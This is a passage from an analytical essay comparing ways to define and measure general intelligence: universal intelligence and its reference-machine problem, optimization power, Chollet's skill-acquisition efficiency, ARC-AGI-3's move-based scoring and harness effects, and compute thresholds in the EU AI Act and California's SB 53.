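| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
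|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| **A's total** | | | **0.5** | **0.125** |
| **B's total** | | | **0.375** | **0.75** |

On the first machine, A wins by 0.5 to 0.375. The second machine reverses the complexities, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.125 even though the two agents are the same.

The effect of switching universal machines is limited, because any universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator, a program of some fixed length $c$. Switching can therefore raise the complexity of an object by at most $c$ bits, and reduce an environment's weight by a factor of at most $2^c$. But this limit still allows large changes. A translator of 100 bits, about the size of a dozen typed characters, allows a factor of $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$.

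The constant does less harm when a system only has to predict. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), switching machines changes the upper limit on a system's mistakes by only a constant when it predicts a computable sequence. A few hundred extra mistakes hardly matter over a billion predictions. They can matter more for an agent that acts, because it may never try the action that would show it was wrong.

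Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI perform badly. For any fixed pattern of behaviour that a computer could follow, they construct a machine that gives one environment a very high weight. In this environment everything is normal as long as the agent keeps to the pattern, but any departure means a reward of zero forever, which they call "hell". An AIXI that starts with these weights will keep to the pattern unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and as long as it does, it never learns that hell isn't real. If the pattern gets one in three yes-or-no predictions right, so does this AIXI, whereas tossing a coin would get about half right.

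The measure can fail just as badly. Suppose 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that one action. For any given AIXI, one can choose a machine on which its first action leads to no reward. One can also choose a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

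Allowing only reasonable machines would require a good definition of "reasonable", which nobody has found. Requiring short translators between machines may not exclude the bad ones. If an AIXI keeps to its pattern whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translator that lets the bad machine run the good machine's programs needs only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the pattern is simple. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable ranking exists.

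Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on this measure, which Hutter co-invented, are "entirely subjective". But their proofs concern machines designed to skew the scores, and don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank agents very differently. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. That prediction may be true, but nobody has built such agents to test it.

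### No-free-lunch theorems

Treating all possible tasks equally avoids the need to choose weights when the set of tasks is finite, but the resulting score is useless for comparing programs. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. Each of the eight possible beginnings continues once with 0 and once with 1, so whatever rule the program follows, it gets exactly eight of the 16 possible sequences right.

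David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. This is known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Some critics concluded from it that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally.

That is correct, but it means that differences in intelligence come entirely from the choice of weights, which people can reasonably question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple hypotheses works well if the world is simple. The laws of physics seem fairly short, but a country's tax law is long, and an accountant who preferred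 the simplest version of it would make mistakes.

### Turning the equation into a test

The first practical test of this kind, the C-Test, came before the equation. José Hernández-Orallo designed it in the late 1990s as a set of letter sequences that resemble IQ questions but have a calculated complexity. For example, the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, so the next letter is g. The measure of complexity also counts running time, which avoids the problem of programs that never stop. People's results looked sensible, but Legg and Hutter objected that the test covers only observation, while succeeding in the world also requires action.

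Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive successor, the "anytime" test. New Atlas describes it as suitable for any subject, biological or not, at any speed or level of intelligence. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The exercises begin with very simple environments and become more complex as the subject succeeds. Rewards are balanced so that random behaviour scores zero on average.

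Researchers on the anYnt project, which developed the test, later gave a simplified version to a small group of people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The people and the algorithm scored about the same. People may be no better than a simple algorithm in randomly generated worlds, as Legg and Hutter had half suspected, but it seems at least as likely that the environments were too simple to require most human abilities. Either way, a test that can't distinguish people from Q-learning is not much use for recognising AGI.

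Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, followed the original equation more closely with a score they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random values. They generated random BF programs and used each one as an environment.

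Random generation takes care of the weights. If a computer chooses every bit by a virtual coin toss, a particular program of 10 bits comes up about once in 1,024 tries, and one of 11 bits half as often. Legg and Veness could therefore take a plain average of an agent's rewards:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs in the sample, and $\hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent earned from program $p_i$. To deal with programs that never stop, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in one turn. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random would score zero on average.

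The agents ranked in a sensible order. Simple learning algorithms beat random behaviour, more sophisticated ones beat the simple ones, and a computable approximation of AIXI scored highest. This is some evidence that the measure can work without an unusual choice of machine, at least for ranking a few learning algorithms from that time.

Legg and Veness made many choices. They picked the language and the time limit, and they excluded programs that ignored the agent's actions or produced no output. They explain that a machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments based on lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. Ideally, they would like a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge came up about as often as it does in life. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to judge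 how common each challenge is.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no meaning until someone makes these choices. In Majumdar's framework, a system $A$ can be AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution $\mu$ that gives the probability of each task, a performance measure $\Pi$ and a budget $B$ for resources such as computation and time. (Here $\mu$ does not denote a single environment.) The system must then satisfy nine axioms.

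| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Succeed on all but a small share of the tasks |
| Adaptivity | Become competent at a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after experience with others |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it can do each alone |
| Robustness | Lose little when tasks change in permitted ways |
| Autonomy | Achieve high-level goals without reprogramming |
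| Tool use | Do measurably better with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Judge accurately how likely it is to succeed |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the rules it has to follow |

The breadth axiom, for instance, requires that

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly drawn task, $\theta$ is the pass mark for a single task and $\delta$ is the share of failures allowed. This is more exact than most definitions of AGI, and including the budget corrects an omission in Legg and Hutter's equation.

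Majumdar's central theorem is that a system can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. This is true, because a system that can do one task but not another will pass a breadth test containing only the first and fail one containing only the second. But several of Majumdar's stronger conclusions do not follow.

A tiny shift in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from being AGI only if the system was already close to failing, which is true of any test with a pass mark. Majumdar's claim that "arbitrarily small perturbations" can do this is therefore too broad. Suppose the axiom allows 5% failures, and a system can do every task that currently comes up. If 1% of the tasks change to ones it can't do, it fails 1% of the time and still passes. Majumdar's proof uses a shift larger than the permitted failure rate. The proof that no system can be robust to every kind of change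 has a similar flaw, since it works only if the axiom allows no failures.

Majumdar also argues that no definition can work for every distribution, but a definition that requires a good score on every task does. By the theorem, the lowest average score that any mixture of a finite set of tasks can produce is the system's score on its worst task. For example, a calculator that can add any two two-digit numbers will get full marks on a test of such sums however a teacher mixes the questions. The requirement becomes very strict when the set of tasks is large, but it is still meaningful.

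One of Majumdar's supporting lemmas is false and conflicts with the transfer axiom. The lemma limits the benefit of earlier experience by how much information the earlier tasks contain about which task comes next. When tasks are independent random draws, they contain no such information, so the lemma implies that the benefit is zero. But a student who practises 100 random algebra problems usually does better on the next one, even though the first 100 give no clue to which problem it will be. The transfer axiom requires a benefit above zero, so if the lemma were true, no system could satisfy the axioms.

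Majumdar's most dramatic claim is that no computer program, including the system itself, can reliably determine whether a system is AGI. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for all other programs, whether what they compute has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. No program can always determine whether another program will *ever* print the number 7, but one can find out whether it prints 7 within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. Similarly, an examiner with a finite list of tasks can run the agent on each one until the budget is used up.

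Majumdar infers that AI systems can't improve themselves by a process that depends on certifying their own generality. Even if certification were impossible in general, a system could still test whether its successor did better on the tasks that mattered, as human engineers do.

A claim about generality should still state its tasks, their weights and the budget. Majumdar does not cite Legg and Hutter, although their equation already specifies the tasks and weights once a reference machine is chosen. Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors", which is fair if the forecaster never says what AGI would have to do. The criticism would not apply to a forecast that an AI system will complete all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index by 2029 for less than $150 each.

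### All computable worlds, or ours?

People live in only one world, so a high average score over all computable worlds may not be worth much to them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system already contained a lot of knowledge about roads, while AIXI would first have to learn that roads exist. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

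Hutter had proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property, so it is not a useful guarantee. For any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

Genewein and colleagues answer the objection partly by comparing AIXI, which is a method of learning, with the algorithm that trains a model, not with the finished model. Before comparing AIXI with a trained driving system, one would have to give AIXI the data that system was trained on. A specialised system might still do better on a particular benchmark, but they expect AIXI to overtake it as the range of tasks grows.

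They also accept that the measure could be limited to tasks of "current and future human interest". One way to do this is to remove every other task, but that would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. AIXI has the best average over all computable environments because it gives every one of them some weight. If a test leaves most of them out, an agent that gives the missing ones no weight from the start can do better. The list of tasks would also go out of date, as a fixed basket of paid work does.

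The other way is to keep every computable task but give more weight to the ones people care about, by choosing a reference machine on which those tasks have short programs. AIXI would still have the best average under the new weights. Nobody knows how to write such a machine by hand, so Genewein and colleagues suggest approximating its effect by training a large model on as much data from interesting sources as possible. People would then influence how tasks are weighted through what they had written or recorded.

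## Should a definition count results or the efficiency of learning?

Legg and Hutter's equation scores an agent on its results, however much computation it used. Other researchers think intelligence lies in getting results from limited resources, so their definitions weigh what a system achieves against the resources it uses. Under these definitions, a system that depends on enormous resources would be penalized, even if it achieved more than any other.

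### Optimization power

In *Optimization* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how unlikely a system's achievement would be by chance. One ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then finds the share $q$ that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. Its optimization power, in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

Suppose a courier company has 1,024 possible delivery routes and wants the shortest. A program that finds the shortest route has hit a one-in-1,024 target, which scores 10 bits. Finding the second-shortest scores 9 bits, because two routes are at least that good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits.

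This unit doesn't refer to people, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are possible and what the system prefers. These choices can produce strange scores. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads. That AI could score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporized the coin and built a vast machine to check that the coin was gone.

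Another reader compared two targets for a sequence of 10 million binary digits. If every digit has to match the one before, only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so producing one of them is worth 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Producing a sequence that plays as a pleasant song is worth less, because many more sequences qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the constant sequence is easy only for someone who sees the pattern, and would be the harder target for someone guessing blindly. That is true, but it means bits measure how hard a target is to hit by guessing, which may have little to do with how hard it is for an actual system to hit.

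Guessing also works if a program can guess often enough. A program that picks routes at random will find the shortest of the 1,024 after about 1,024 tries on average, and so score the same 10 bits as a clever one. As one reader of *Optimization* pointed out, if the resources used don't matter, the best algorithm is usually to try everything.

Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and concluded that intelligence is "efficient optimization". By this standard evolution is stupid because it needed millions of species and billions of years, even though it produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* defended the original measure, arguing that it already accounts for resources because a system that wastes time or runs out of memory achieves less. This works if every system has the same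 resources, but otherwise a rich owner can make up for a system's waste by giving it more.

Literally dividing results by the resources used also causes problems. Random search gains one bit each time the number of tries doubles, so it averages half a bit per try on a one-in-two target and about a hundredth of a bit per try on a one-in-1,024 target. By this measure, the same method is about 50 times less intelligent on the harder problem. Dividing by time would make intelligence proportional to a computer's clock speed, and a commenter on *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster.

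Comparing a system with random search on the same target is one way to avoid the first problem. A system that needs $n$ tries to hit a $b$-bit target is $2^b/n$ times as fast as random search, an advantage of $b - \log_2 n$ bits. Random search then scores about zero on every problem, and a program that finds a one-in-a-million answer in 1,000 tries scores about 10. But the formula counts only tries, so computing for a year before each try doesn't lower a program's score.

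### Learning a new skill from little experience

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, moved the question from solving a problem to learning a new kind of problem. A program can become superhuman at Go through millions of practice games and still be unable to learn anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is

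$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

Here $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. $P$ is priors, how much of the solution the system had before it started, and $E$ is experience, how much relevant information it received while learning. The full measure averages this over many tasks and training courses, giving more weight to tasks that people value more.

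Suppose two people learn a new card game to the same standard, with $GD = 0.4$ and $E = 0.3$ for both. One already plays a similar game ($P = 0.5$) and scores 0.5. The other has hardly played cards ($P = 0.1$) and scores 1. If the final test only repeated the practice hands, memorising them would be enough, so $GD$ would be zero and both would score 0.

Chollet defines all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's score. The formula also has no term for computation, so a system that learns from three examples gets the same score whether it takes a second or a century.

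Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system, in this sense, has finite computing power, works in real time and has to accept tasks that nobody foresaw. A program that sorts a list isn't intelligent by this definition, because it has all the knowledge and resources it needs. Neither is AIXI, which has unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, thought that including resource limits in the definition was superfluous or wrong. Wang's definition doesn't provide a score, so it doesn't show which of two adaptive systems is more capable.

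Michael Timothy Bennett's 2025 overview of AGI also treats intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. Such a system would have to form hypotheses and choose experiments with little data and energy, which Bennett considers the current bottlenecks. To learn from less data, Bennett recommends choosing the hypothesis that is no more specific than necessary instead of the shortest one. The length of a hypothesis depends on the language it is written in, and Leike and Hutter exploited this weakness in universal intelligence.

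Researchers can in principle count the examples, energy and computation a system uses without mentioning people, but in practice they refer to people when they choose the tasks and the pass mark. Chollet wanted to measure "human-like general intelligence", and Bennett uses a human profession as the standard.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is a poor model of generality because it isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, which feel easy but are hard for computers. People don't notice most of what they can't do, so they think their abilities are more general than they are.

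Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human player ever, but writing a program that plays far better isn't particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, all of whom are bad at it. They offer this as a reply to the claim that humanity is general because some person can specialise in any given task.

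A different proposed goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and to do useful things they can't. Such a system could be highly specialised at any given moment. The measure is how quickly it learns a new task and how many tasks it can learn.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. The claim is that a brain, like an idealised computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, not that people do well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general" for that reason. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

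The reply is correct about possible problems. Suppose a rule takes the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and gives one yes-or-no result. There are about a million combinations of answers, so there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such rules. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising a million results. But computers can't find a pattern in them either, and hardly anyone needs to learn one. Among problems with some structure, people can learn a great variety, including law, surgery and juggling. Whether that makes people "general" depends on which problems one counts.

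People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Whether people can play superhuman chess depends on whether a person with a computer counts as one system.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject most existing definitions because they require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable. Some of their arguments are weak. They call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but generality can come in degrees. They also argue that a system with finite energy can't learn infinitely many tasks, since the energy for each would shrink to nothing. This assumes that the system must learn each task separately, but a child who has learned long multiplication can multiply infinitely many pairs of numbers.

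Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition has similar problems. OpenAI's charter fails their test because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing, but the list of important tasks keeps growing too. A tester could take a sample of new tasks and measure how quickly a system learns them, which is an advantage over testing everything, but would still have to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples or dollars. Although they want to stop treating people as the model of generality, people still decide what is important and set the pass mark.

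### A test that counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 is the most developed attempt to turn Chollet's idea into a test. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

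The designers tried to give every player the same priors. The games assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

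The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also had to rule out wins by luck. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that random search could beat some of the early games. For the final version, the designers required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In Yudkowsky's units, beating such a level counts as at least 13 bits.

The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the AI system needs $a$, its score on that level is

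$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Squaring the ratio punishes a system that tries everything until something works.

The unit of measurement comes from human play. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's number of moves, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the change to reduce the effect of one lucky run. If the second-best player needed 10 moves and the median player 14, the same 20-move performance by a system would have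 scored 25% under the old rule and scores 49% under the new one.

The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread, since it means only that at least two people in ten solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. In a forum post, *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 complains that the rules guarantee high human scores, penalize anything below them and don't register anything above, so the result is nearly pass or fail. That overstates the problem, since a system that needs 20% more moves than the baseline still scores 69%. But the complaint about the ceiling is fair, because a system that uses half as many moves as the human baseline on every level scores 100%, the same as one that just matches it.

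The test could do without the human unit. The designers already estimate the fewest moves a player who knew the rules would need, and they could divide by that number instead. Human ability would still affect the choice of games, because every game has to be one that people can solve.

### Where a system begins and ends

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that passes information to a model and determines what it can remember.

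The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move but keeps any notes the model writes in its replies. The other harness uses the provider's own memory features, which preserve the reasoning and replace the record with a summary when it gets too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same gap in later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
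|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, but on ARC Prize's *Results* page, where scores are higher, it scores 97.72% and ranks behind GPT-6.2.

Astra needed the memory in OpenAI's harness to score so well, but it also used that memory much better than an older model did, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard harness. But when OpenAI gave the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same two memory features in July, its score on the public games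 rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to treat all companies' models alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a test without that reasoning measures a system that few customers use. Both positions are reasonable, since ARC Prize's is about comparing models and OpenAI's is about what a product can do.

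In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives a good reason for this distinction. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained a strategy that people had worked out, and it didn't transfer. In Chollet's formula, that strategy would count as part of the priors.

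One difficult case is a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code. For a single game, it wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a patrol predictor. Because Astra wrote these programs itself, they seem to be part of its achievement. But the human testers had no computer to program, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A measure of results can treat everything the user runs as one system, but a measure of efficiency needs a more careful boundary because it has to separate what the system worked out from what somebody gave it. "Astra scored 99.9%" is therefore incomplete without the fact that Astra had its provider's memory and no extra tools.

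### What a count of moves leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra moves, but as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can reason for any length of time without losing credit. A model that simulates a million sequences of moves and plays the best one scores the same as a model that finds the answer immediately, so the test discourages brute force only in the moves actually played.

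Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on the resource being measured. In one run with the provider's harness, it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, making it about twice as efficient as a typical successful player. With the same settings, the 55 games used for the official score cost $17,332, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 25 times as much per game as a tester, although some of the testers' attempts failed.

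The gap would be much larger if only energy counted. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. However, comparing that with Astra's retail price would be unfair, because the price also covers chips, buildings and staff.

A count of moves also leaves out what a system learned before the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a case from the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, which represents colours only as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta in its reasoning, though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour or named the test. It had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

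The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a similar suspicion about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it.

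Chollet's formula would lower a system's score for that practice, but an outsider can't measure the practice without knowing the training data. People also bring experience to the games. Many of ARC Prize's testers had presumably played video games for years, and all of them had learned from everyday life how objects fall and bounce. The designers can try to make the games unfamiliar to everyone, but players will still differ in how much relevant experience they have.

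### Large budgets and scarce data

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC-AGI within the test's spending limit. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The larger run earned about 1/150 as many points per unit of computation, but someone who needed the extra correct answers and could afford them would still have chosen it.

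The ratio of problems solved to dollars spent will nearly always favour small budgets, because most systems solve the easiest problems first. Suppose system A solves 50 problems out of 100 with $10 and 55 with $10,000, while system B solves 10 with $10 and 90 with $10,000. A student with $10 should use A, and a government with $10,000 should use B. The ratio is highest for A with $10, but it doesn't show that B solves 35 more problems than A when each has $10,000. Reporting results at several budgets would show which system is better at each one, and nobody would have to decide which was more intelligent overall.

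Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2008. He defined intelligence by efficiency, but wrote that the power of an optimization process is what matters when discussing whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. An AI that empties someone's bank account does the same harm to that person even if it was wasteful. Similarly, the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem found a proof, though they may have been wasteful too.

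Counting results also has a weakness, because results can come from wealth or luck as well as ability. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve far more than Einstein could, but is no more intelligent than before. Stating the budget helps here too, because the money then counts as a resource the idiot was given.

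Efficient learning matters most when money can't buy more examples or attempts. If a new disease has infected only 50 people, more computing won't produce a 51st case to learn from. A pilot whose engine fails in an unfamiliar way can't crash 1,000 times to find the best response. A system that learns from few examples would be valuable in both situations, even if its computation were very expensive, and counting the moves a system makes is a sensible way to look for one. For a mathematical problem with a reliable proof checker, a failed attempt uses only computation, so an inefficient system with a large budget may do just as well.

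## Can training computation or prediction accuracy serve as the measure?

AI developers already record two numbers that involve no human test-takers. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers have used it to decide which models to regulate. Pretraining loss is how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

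### Computation thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 first defines a general-purpose AI model in words, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition doesn't mention human performance, but it also doesn't specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. A company needs a more precise test to know whether the Act applies to its model.

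The European Commission supplied a number in guidelines from July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure because it is roughly what a developer needs to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data. A common approximation for language models is

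$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. A billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

The threshold is only indicative, because what a model learned to do can't be inferred from the amount of computation. In one of the Commission's examples, a company trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP solely to transcribe speech. That is ten times the threshold, and the model produces text, but it isn't a general-purpose model because its range of tasks is too narrow.

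The Act has a higher threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard compares machines with other machines, so it rises whenever someone releases a more capable model, but the threshold stays at $10^{25}$ until the Commission changes it. A developer may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

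California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

The main advantage of these thresholds is that a developer can work out a model's training computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. The number is also hard to dispute for anyone with access to the company's records.

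Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Their bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. A list of traits doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train the same model with less computation. However, people have to judge whether a system has a trait, and they may disagree. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

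### Better algorithms, same threshold

Computation thresholds go out of date because training algorithms become more efficient. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, developers can legally build an equally capable model without the paperwork required above the threshold. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run improvement at about threefold a year and cite a higher estimate, about sixfold, for recent models. A model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need only $10^{25}$ in about two years at the lower rate, or about 15 months at the higher one.

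Anthropic's own models seem to show the effect. In March 2025, Willison (2025) published a statement that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a $10^{26}$ FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were still below $10^{26}$ FLOP, many of them far below, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In December, Kaplan (2026) added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these models had advanced the frontier. California's threshold would therefore leave out models that were among the best in the world when they were released.

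Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models were typically too high. Outsiders have little information to base such estimates on. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. If the chips averaged 35% of that speed, training took about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and if they averaged 50%, about $3.2 \times 10^{25}$. The estimate depends on the leaked data and on a guess about that percentage.

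Even with perfect records, training computation can rank models in the wrong order. Each major GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that trend, it would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP, but Transformer reports an estimate by Epoch AI that its pretraining used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which many people had found disappointing. Training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs, which was a large part of how 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

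Computation is still important. Kaplan, who thinks algorithmic progress has recently done more than computation to improve models, still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to try out new algorithms.

One could correct for better algorithms by multiplying a model's training computation by the efficiency of its training method. Measuring that efficiency means comparing how much computation old and new methods need to reach the same performance, so the correction still requires a measure of performance. For language models, researchers have most often used pretraining loss.

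### Prediction is compression

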